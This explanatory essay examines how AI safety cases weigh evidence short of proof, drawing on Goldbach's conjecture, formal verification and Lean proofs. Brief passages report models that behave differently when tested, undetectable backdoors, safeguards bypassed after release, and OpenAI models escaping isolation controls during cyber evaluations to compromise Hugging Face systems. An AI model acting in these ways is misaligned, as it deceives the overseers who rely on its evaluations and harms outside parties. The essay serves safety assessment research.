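# How AI safety cases should weigh evidence that falls short of proof

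## Evidence without proof, and what a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways for decades, and since 2024 AI developers have begun writing them for their most capable models. But an AI safety case has to establish many things that nobody knows how to prove.

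Suppose a company wants to release a new language model to anyone with an online account, and claims that the model will not help with a serious cyberattack. The company has tested the model on several hundred hacking exercises, and it failed the hard ones. Outside specialists have spent two weeks trying to get better results from it, with little success. These results support the claim, but a user with a cleverer prompt or better tools may still get further after release. So the company, and whoever reviews its decision, must judge how strongly the results support the claim.

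Mathematicians have long made judgements from evidence that falls short of proof. Although they had no proof, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood wrote in 1922 that there was no reasonable doubt about Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* cites their remark as one sign that number theorists widely share this confidence.

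### Deductive and non-deductive support

In a deduction, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: all even numbers greater than 2 are composite (they have divisors besides 1 and themselves), and 1058 is even and greater than 2, so 1058 is composite. If the premises are true, nothing learned later about 1058 can make the conclusion false.

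Non-deductive evidence makes a statement more credible without logically guaranteeing it. In *Non-Deductive Logic in Mathematics*, the philosopher of mathematics James Franklin gives the example of inferring that the second million digits of π will show no pattern because the first million show none. The premise could be true and the conclusion false. Still, someone who had computed the first million digits could reasonably expect no pattern in the second million, and would have more reason to than someone who had computed only twenty digits. The company's hacking exercises give the same kind of support, which comes in degrees and which a single new fact can weaken or destroy.

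### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts developers commonly use to build a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a trustworthy record of fact, such as a test result or an operating log. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.

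In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) add that a developer must define the scope (which system, how it is released and to whom) and the objective (how safe is safe enough). Their illustrative sketch treats a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Under their approach, a reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise. Several hundred exercises cannot directly measure a chance of one in ten million, so the developer has to rely heavily on argument.

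For the company with the new model, the case comes down to four claims:

1. **The capability claim.** The model lacks the skill to give real help with a serious cyberattack.
2. **The detection claim.** If the model had that skill, the tests would have revealed it.
3. **The match claim.** The conditions of deployment match the conditions of the tests.
4. **The safeguards claim.** Whatever dangerous help the model could still give, the safeguards will catch it.

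If a model fails a series of exercises, this supports the capability claim only if the detection claim holds, because a weak test finds nothing whether or not the model has the skill. The match claim is needed to apply the result outside the laboratory, where people may attach new tools to the model or ask for things no tester thought of. The safeguards claim matters to the extent that the capability claim is wrong. It needs its own tests, which raise the same questions about detection and match.

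Developers now find the capability claim harder to make. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyber capability. New monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. A developer whose model is near such a threshold must rely on the safeguards claim instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise links the risk of someone misusing a model for a cyberattack to the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

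The argument is the easiest of the three parts to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a template for cyber safety cases, built by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, because it places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. The omission matters because a system can fail an exercise and still have the skill it tests. The developer has to use the argument to explain why the failure is good evidence that the skill is missing.

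### From nuclear power to frontier AI

Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues write that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following set rules of product design. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Safety cases made developers responsible for doing so, and the practice spread to defence, aerospace and, more recently, autonomous vehicles. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, and some critics think they breed false assurance.

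In 2024, Buhl's group and another led by Joshua Clymer published proposals for safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which extends the idea from releasing a model to training it. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

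Safety engineers have criticized some of this work. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe because a search shortly before release found no faults. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a bird-strike test is one step among many. A developer who knows only that the model failed the exercises has much less evidence than an engineer who knows why an engine ought to survive a bird strike and can treat a passed test as confirmation of the design.

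### Five kinds of reasoning

Part of the difficulty comes from how AI systems are developed. Lee and colleagues note that a classical safety case, in aerospace, rail or nuclear power, starts from a precise specification, and that its authors can break a claim about the whole system into claims about its components. A large language model has no such specification. Its developers train it on a simple objective and find out afterwards what it can do. Lee and colleagues therefore expect an AI safety case to combine five kinds of reasoning.

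| Reasoning | Example from Lee and colleagues | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive: the conclusion follows from the premises | A system with no external network access cannot send sensitive data out | It needs stable premises, and learned behaviour seldom supplies them |
| Inductive: from observed cases to a general conclusion | A new model version matches two predecessors on safety benchmarks, and both ran safely for over a year | The test cases may not represent real use |
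| Abductive: from an observation to its best explanation | Engineers suspect a memory leak behind repeated crashes, repair the memory management, and the crashes stop | Experts may settle on a plausible but wrong explanation |
| Statistical: from data to a quantified uncertainty | A system's estimated risk score is 0.18, and the organisation's limit is 0.25 | The result depends on the choice of metric and on assumptions such as independence |
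| Analogical: from a similar system to this one | A diagnostic tool shares its architecture and data checks with one that hospitals have used safely for two years | The support fades as the two systems diverge |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion, and only if its premises are true. Lee and colleagues describe a document-evaluation system with four layers of protection. They deduce that the system is acceptable because each layer meets its acceptance criteria. But the evidence that one of the layers does so is inductive, since it consists of the system's scores above 95 per cent on fairness and robustness tests. The deduction also needs the premise that meeting all the criteria is enough for safety, and someone has to defend that premise on other grounds.

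The company's case draws on most of the five kinds of reasoning. The detection claim makes the step from failed exercises to a missing skill abductive, though it looks inductive. The company has to work out whether the model failed because it lacks the skill, because the testers prompted it badly, or because it held back. The match claim is largely analogical. The safeguards claim might rest on deduction for access controls and on statistics for a monitor that catches some fraction of bad requests.

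### What "probably true" can mean

An assessor who finds the evidence for a claim strong will want to call the claim probable. This sounds like a mistake for mathematical statements, because their truth does not vary from trial to trial. The second million digits of π, for example, either had a pattern or did not before anyone computed them. If probability measured only how often things happen, a mathematical conjecture could only have a probability of 0 or 1.

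The usual answer distinguishes chance from ignorance. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter flips a coin, looks at it, covers it and asks for your probability that it is heads. Most people hesitate and then say "50–50". The coin has landed, so no randomness remains and the number measures only your ignorance. On this view, you can say "the conjecture is probably true" even though its truth is already settled, because the statement describes your state of knowledge.

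A person guessing at the coin lacks an observation, but a mathematician may already have everything needed to settle a conjecture, because the axioms may entail it. By the ordinary rules of probability, whatever the evidence entails has probability 1. Franklin writes P(h|e) for the degree to which evidence e supports a hypothesis h, and asks how it can be anything other than 0 or 1 when both are necessary truths or falsehoods. He answers that two statements can stand in more than one logical relation at once. Before the Greeks developed deductive geometry, people could argue that the next equilateral triangle would have equal angles because every one measured so far had. Geometers later deduced the same conclusion, but this did not make the earlier reasoning bad, because the inductive relation had existed all along beside a deductive one that nobody yet knew.

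This seems to explain correctly why the earlier reasoners were reasonable. But it means that P(h|e) is no longer a single number fixed by h and e alone, since the deductive route gives 1 and the inductive route gives something less. Franklin can accept some imprecision here, because he does not think that every body of evidence yields an exact figure, only that some hypotheses are plainly very likely, or very unlikely, on the evidence.

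Franklin and Spiegelhalter disagree about what the probability is. Franklin considers it a matter of logic, like entailment but weaker. Spiegelhalter considers it a personal or collective judgement, which can be tested against events but is not a property of the world. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, draws a similar distinction between Spiegelhalter's pragmatic view and that of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, for whom probability is objective although it concerns knowledge. If two reviewers assign different probabilities after reading the same safety case, Franklin's view implies that at least one of them has misjudged the evidence. Spiegelhalter's view allows that both may be reasonable, and that we learn whom to trust by comparing their past judgements with what happened.

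On either view, it makes sense to give the capability claim a probability. Whether the model has the skill is already settled, like the result of the covered coin toss. But the match claim depends partly on what users will do after release, so our uncertainty about it comes from both ignorance and chance.

### Why compare with mathematics

Non-deductive reasoning is easier to see in mathematics than almost anywhere else. Franklin observes that the digits of π are the same in all possible worlds, lawful or chaotic. Laws of nature therefore can't explain why an inference about those digits is good, as they might for the inference from past flames that the next flame will be hot. The explanation must lie in the relation between the evidence and the hypothesis. George Pólya, a mathematician, set out rules for such reasoning in 1954. Many conjectures have also eventually been proved or disproved,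 so we can look back and ask which kinds of evidence deserved the trust they got. We can rarely do this with safety claims, since a year without a disaster may reflect a safe system or a lucky one.

The comparison has limits, and most of them make the AI assessor's position worse. Unlike a mathematical object, an AI model can change. Lee and colleagues point out that its developer may retrain it or give it new tools, and that a business relying on another company's model may get an altered version without notice. Evidence about last month's version may then not apply to the current one.

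Testing an AI model also differs from checking even numbers against Goldbach's conjecture because the act of testing may affect the result. A model may be able to recognise that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

Outsiders can also repeat a mathematician's calculation. But in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026) complains that when an AI laboratory publishes its safety assessments, nobody outside can confirm that the testers examined the system the public is using or that the test transcript is complete.

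An assessor's task is in one respect easier than proving a conjecture about all even numbers. A single exception refutes the conjecture, however large the number, whereas a safety case covers a particular system in a particular setting and may tolerate exceptions if they are rare enough.

The last difference is that a false safety claim can injure people who had no part in the decision, while a false conjecture outside cryptography does little more than waste mathematicians' time. Even gathering evidence for a safety claim can do damage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full cyber capability.

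## What can be proved about an AI system, and where proof stops

A developer who could prove the capability claim would not need to argue about what several hundred failed exercises mean. Some researchers think developers of powerful systems should have to offer proof, or at least a mathematically justified bound on the risk. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for this at length in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

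### The case for demanding proof

Dalrymple and colleagues first point out that testing can miss serious problems. Evaluators spent several months testing ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its public release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that testers would find almost impossible to detect without knowing its trigger. And a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the problem to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers needed a better theory of civil engineering to bring the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

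"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a "guaranteed safe" system as one that has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification defines, also in mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the specification would limit the risk that a sequence has harmful uses. The verifier would have to show that every sequence the machine makes stays within that limit.

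With all three, a developer's proof would cover every input, including the ones no tester thought of, and it would hold whether or not the model could tell a test from real use. The company with the new language model could drop its detection claim. A regulator would not have to trust the company or understand the model. Finding a proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one.

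"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" uses "guarantee" for more than outright proof, and grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated tools that search for bad inputs are level 4. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where a finite run of the verifier is enough to establish how much is left unchecked. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the case where that bound is zero.

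Even a bound of zero depends on the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee over 1,000 steps falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To reduce the risk over the same 1,000 steps to one in ten million, the threshold in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, ε would have to be about one in ten billion. Someone has to estimate ε from evidence about the world, because no proof supplies it.

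### Modelling the world and defining harm

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs concern symbols, not physical things. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool gave them a guarantee that bugs would not make the software fail, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer running the software. By one analysis Dickson cites, programming faults account for about 20 per cent of the total failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of that risk.

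Proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless is harder still, because a verifier would need a model of what the sequence does inside a human body. Dickson reports that in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares demanding such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

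Defenders of the proposal answer that it can aim for narrower guarantees. A commenter on Dickson's article points out that Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine needs a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for comparing them, but no simulated bodies. This seems right, but the narrower guarantee would not stop someone from making a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. Another commenter, Martinez Suñe, replies that the approach seeks a quantified bound on the risk and does not depend on a failure rate of zero. That corrects Dickson's description of the goal but doesn't answer the objection about modelling, because the bound is only as reliable as the world model used to derive it.

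People are perhaps the hardest part of the world to model, and a chatbot's advice does harm through whoever acts on it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model can list a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe under every behaviour in the set. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, one critic asks how anyone would construct such a set for human psychology. A set wide enough to include everything people might do will include someone misusing almost any useful answer, so the verifier can approve almost nothing. If the modellers narrow the set, they may leave out the behaviour that leads to harm.

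The specification is also hard to write, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede, because "harm" is a vague word and people disagree about edge cases. A developer could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs. Or the developer could choose something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system optimising against that measure may satisfy it while causing harm it does not capture.

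Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. It isn't clear that this follows, because a planner can steer towards situations it understands and correct its mistakes on the way, while a guarantee has to cover situations nobody planned for. Accurate prediction is also not enough for safety, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can still lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates (Yu, 2026, *Towards Safe World Models*).

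The better reply is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. A reviewer can then dispute a particular assumption that a test score alone might have hidden. But the reviewer still has to use non-deductive evidence to decide whether the assumption is true.

### What developers can prove in 2026

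A computer program, unlike a human body, is already a formal object, and proof about programs has advanced quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project.

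OSS-Fuzz tests software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describes how researchers converted these existing tests into formal specifications, and how Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory error. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs of that size, so fuzzing could not have tested them all. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

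These results are strong but narrow. A library can be free of memory errors and still compute the wrong answer. Ruling that out requires a specification of the right answer, which Claude could write for the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method with a published standard. The proofs also cover machine code for only one family of processors, RISC-V, and assume that the chip's behavior matches its formal description. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

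AI developers can use proof immediately on the ordinary software around the model. Proofs about isolation controls, such as the controls OpenAI's models bypassed, could rule out whole classes of escape, but not escapes by routes the specification omits.

Proving properties of the model itself is harder. Researchers can prove local robustness for some neural networks, meaning that no sufficiently small change to a given input will change the network's answer. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the limit for proofs about properties of this kind at about a million neurons in special cases. The overview is undated, so newer tools may have exceeded that limit. A proof also requires an exact statement of the property. Researchers can state robustness exactly because it is a relation between a network's numerical inputs and outputs, but nobody has a comparable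 statement of what it is to give real help with a cyberattack.

Developers can also replace the network with something easier to verify. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted a Python program from it, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof covers only the extracted program, so the developer must either deploy that program or show that the network always agrees with it.

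### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics shows how much a proof settles in the best conditions, where there is no physical world to model. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He released it on 20 November 2026. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that only a four-page note came with it. Alpöge is still trying to absorb the mathematics. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that the AI's version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge found it unreadable.

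Experts therefore could not accept the proof in the usual way, by reading it. Yet within about a day a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressed full confidence that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

Lean relies on a small core program, the kernel, to accept or reject proofs, so a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that 2026 brought a spike of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. The usual remedy is to run several checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug.

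Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the results as they came in. All 175,187 files compiled without error, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker, nanoda, accepted the full proof after 28 minutes. Another, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files but passed them after Sutherland raised the limit. Breitner's checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. It has been proved, relative to set theory, that con-leche cannot accept a false proof. This result also answers the worry that Lean's logic might have a flaw common to all the checkers.

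Together these checks leave very little doubt that the code proves the formal statement. Part of that assurance is still non-deductive, because it comes from the agreement of separately written programs and from dozens of people who compiled the code on their own machines and got the same result.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

No checker can establish that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. It gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

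If a formal statement were false by mistake, the error would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume it does.

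The Riemann hypothesis was in a much better position. In Mathlib's one-line version, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can compare this with a textbook, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement in Mathlib more than a year before the proof, so nobody had shaped it to suit Alpöge's argument. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's.

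Few statements are so easy to inspect. The company Axiom Math recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions, and that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This is abductive reasoning. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and the proof would then have failed. The evidence is good, but it would not reveal an error that made the theorem easier to prove without making it false.

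A safety specification is harder to inspect than any of these because its meaning is less settled than that of the Riemann hypothesis, for example. Two security experts may disagree about whether a hint that saves an attacker an afternoon counts as real help.

### Which of the four claims are open to proof

In the company's safety case, the safeguards claim contains the parts that are easiest to prove. A login check is ordinary software, and the company could in principle prove that nobody gets past it without the right credentials. Proving that a learned monitor flags dangerous requests would be harder, because the proof would need a formal definition of "dangerous".

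The capability claim can be proved only relative to a threat model. Once the company fixes the network's weights and settings, it can precisely state the claim that no prompt below a certain length makes the network complete a particular hacking exercise. This claim is about a finite computation, so a proof or a counterexample exists, even if finding either is computationally infeasible. To conclude that the network gives no real help with a serious cyberattack, the company also needs a model of what attackers already know, which tools they will attach and what counts as help.

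Neither kind of proof is available for the detection claim, the claim that the tests would have revealed the skill if the model had it. To prove it, the company would need a model of how well human testers write prompts and a formal definition of the skill that did not depend on the tests. With such a definition, it could try to prove the capability claim directly.

The match claim cannot be proved for a different reason. The claim is that the assumed conditions are the real ones, and any proof relative to a model of deployment already assumes this. The company can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the released file is the one it tested, as Sutherland's page allows for the Lean files, but this doesn't establish what users will do with the file.

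The company should prove what it can and state exactly what each proof assumes. For access-control software with a proof like those for the 123 libraries, it would have to write down the 64-megabyte limit, the formal description of the chip and the restriction to memory errors. Each assumption then becomes a claim in the safety case that the company must support with tests, experience or expert judgement.

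## Checking cases in mathematics

Instance checking means verifying a general statement one case at a time. It is the closest thing in mathematics to testing a model on several hundred hacking exercises, though mathematicians have checked far more cases. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014), in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. That is still the record, according to *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026). Nobody has found a counterexample or proved the conjecture.

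It isn't obvious how much these checks should raise anyone's confidence. Hardy and Littlewood were already confident in 1922, before the checks had reached 100,000, a milestone the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1938. Their confidence therefore didn't depend on the later checks, which cover about 40 trillion times as many numbers.

### Whether small numbers are a fair sample

The philosopher Alan Baker argued in 2007 that checking cases should not raise confidence in a conjecture about all numbers. Baker (2024), in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, restates the argument before rejecting it. Any number we can check has only finitely many numbers below it and infinitely many above. Baker called a number "minute" if we can write it in ordinary decimal notation, using exponents but not exponents stacked on exponents, so 4 × 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ are both minute. Numbers' properties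 also vary with their size. For example, no number between 200 and 300 has more than eight prime factors, and primes become rarer as numbers grow. On this argument, the numbers we can check are therefore a biased sample as well as a vanishingly small one.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers replies in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023) that a small sample is a problem only if there is reason to suspect that small cases are unrepresentative. Suppose the largest possible value of some simple quantity in a network of n points were n − 1 for every n up to 10. Gowers might find this very convincing evidence that it was always n − 1, because more complicated behaviour would almost certainly have shown up by then. For a problem like Goldbach's conjecture, he would want to check further, because some phenomena in number theory appear only among very large numbers.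 He thinks that most mathematicians who knew only about the checks up to 4 × 10¹⁸ would call the conjecture probably true, but would allow for a rare exception among larger numbers.

Mathematicians have also counted the ways of writing each even number as a sum of two primes. The number 10 has two (3 + 7 and 5 + 5), while every even number around 100,000 has at least 500. An exception to Goldbach's conjecture would have none, so the smallest numbers are the hardest test. They are unrepresentative in a way that makes the evidence stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links a dramatic rise in confidence in the conjecture to a table of these counts that Georg Cantor published in 1894, which went only as far as 1,000. A random model of the primes also predicts the counts closely.

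For other conjectures, the bias is in the opposite direction. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, gives the example of odd perfect numbers. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Nobody has found an odd one, and mathematicians have proved that any odd perfect number is larger than 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Checking a billion odd numbers below that bound therefore gives no evidence about whether an odd perfect number exists above it.

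Baker now thinks the bias toward small numbers usually helps. Small numbers are more often boundary cases and combine several special properties more often, so a false conjecture is more likely to fail among them. This seems right for Goldbach's conjecture, where the counts support it independently. It is less convincing as a general rule, since several well-known conjectures held in all the small cases and failed for larger numbers.

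### Pólya's two rules

George Pólya's rules for plausible reasoning explain why some checks count for more than others. Suppose a conjecture A implies a consequence B, and B turns out to be true. This makes A much more credible if B would have been very improbable without A, but only a little more credible if B was quite probable anyway.

Gowers derives both rules from Bayes's formula, which gives the probability of A once we have learned B:

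P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / [P(B|A) × P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A)]

Because A implies B, P(B|A) is 1, and the formula becomes:

P(A|B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A)]

How much confirming B supports the conjecture depends on P(B|not A), the probability that B would be true even if the conjecture were false. If the conjecture has a prior probability of 0.5 and P(B|not A) is 0.01, confirming B raises the conjecture's probability to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 0.99. If P(B|not A) is 0.95, the probability rises only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.475), or about 0.51.

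The likelihood ratio measures the same difference. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 100 for the improbable consequence and about 1.05 for the probable one.

People can disagree about P(B|not A), and so about the strength of the evidence. Gowers gives the example that 10,000,000 is a sum of two primes. Someone who knows that large primes are hard to find may think this would be a remarkable coincidence if Goldbach's conjecture were false. A mathematician knows that there are hundreds of thousands of primes below 10,000,000, so some pair would almost certainly add up to it even if the conjecture were false. This one check therefore barely changes the mathematician's confidence in the conjecture.

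A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a consequence of this kind in September 2026: every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Goldbach's conjecture implies this because a prime has exactly one prime factor. The best earlier result, from 2024, covered only sufficiently large even numbers and assumed a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. But about half of all numbers have an odd number of prime factors, so a large even number has very many chances to be such a sum, and the statement would very probably be true even if Goldbach's conjecture were false. The proof is an advance in number theory, but it should barely raise confidence in the conjecture.

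Paseau adds that a proved consequence counts for more when it is close to the conjecture, and that several consequences count for more when they are varied and independent. Harald Helfgott proved in 2013 that every odd number from 7 upwards is the sum of three primes. This is a close consequence of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes.

### What more testing cannot remove

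A false conjecture may have an exception that testers can find, or it may fail only beyond the range that anyone can test. The calculation so far has combined these into a single possibility, "the conjecture is false." The table separates them, gives each possibility an invented prior probability, and assumes that the testers check every case in their range and find no exception.

| Hypothesis | Probability before testing | Chance of finding no exception | Probability after testing |
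|---|---|---|---|
| The conjecture is true | 0.90 | 1 | 0.989 |
| It fails within the tested range | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| It fails only beyond the tested range | 0.01 | 1 | 0.011 |

The testing rules out early failure. The two remaining hypotheses had a total probability of 0.91, so we divide each one's probability by 0.91 to make them add up to 1. The probability of late failure rises slightly, from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. No further test in the same range can reduce it, because the test would find nothing whether the conjecture is true or fails late. The odds of truth against late failure therefore stay at 90 to 1, as they were before the testing, however often it is repeated.

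Reducing the 1.1 per cent requires checking a larger range or finding another kind of evidence. A larger range helps only if a late failure would probably lie in the newly checked part. The rising counts for Goldbach's conjecture are another kind of evidence, because they make a late failure less probable than an early one.

Paseau reaches a related conclusion without assigning particular probabilities. Suppose that every new case adds some support, however little, and that total support can never exceed 1. The support must then rise towards some limit as testers work upwards through the numbers, so beyond a certain point all the remaining cases together add almost nothing. Paseau uses this argument against people who dismiss small cases, since some initial stretch of numbers must provide nearly all the support that checking can ever give. But the argument doesn't establish how long that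 stretch is, or that the limit is close to 1.

### Long runs that ended

The 1 per cent for late failure was invented, but the history of mathematics shows that it should not be zero. In 1919 Pólya himself published a conjecture that failed late. He sorted numbers by whether they have an odd or an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He conjectured that, however far one counts, at least half of the numbers are of the odd type. Baker reports that Pólya had checked this up to 1,500 when he made the conjecture. It first fails at 906,150,257 (Generalist Academy, *Don’t trust the small numbers*, 2022).

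The failure comes late because two effects compete. Among the numbers up to n, the odd type leads by about 0.68 × √n on average. The actual lead also depends on infinitely many waves, which come from the zeros of the zeta function. At any given n, some waves raise the lead and others lower it. The conjecture fails only where enough waves lower it at the same time to cancel the average lead, which is about 20,600 near n = 906 million.

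The waves are also very slow, because they depend on the logarithm of n. The slowest one completes a cycle each time n grows by a factor of about 1.56. Someone who checked every number up to 10¹⁹ would see fewer than 100 of its cycles, so the checks are much less varied than you would expect from their number.

Similar waves delay a failure in the counting of primes. The logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. Up to a million, it gives about 78,628, when the true number is 78,498. The estimate is too high for every x that anyone has checked, up to at least 10¹⁹. It tends to be too high because li(x) in effect counts the square of each prime as half a prime. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often. For the estimate to be too low, many waves must line up to overcome this bias, because even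 the largest is only about a seventh of its size.

In 1933, Stanley Skewes gave the first upper limit for where this happens, a number so large that he had to stack exponents to write it down. Baker notes that a 2010 result lowers the limit to a little over 10³¹⁶. Baker's original paper had used one of Skewes's limits as its only example of a pattern that might hold for every minute number and then fail. The newer limit is minute, so the example no longer works.

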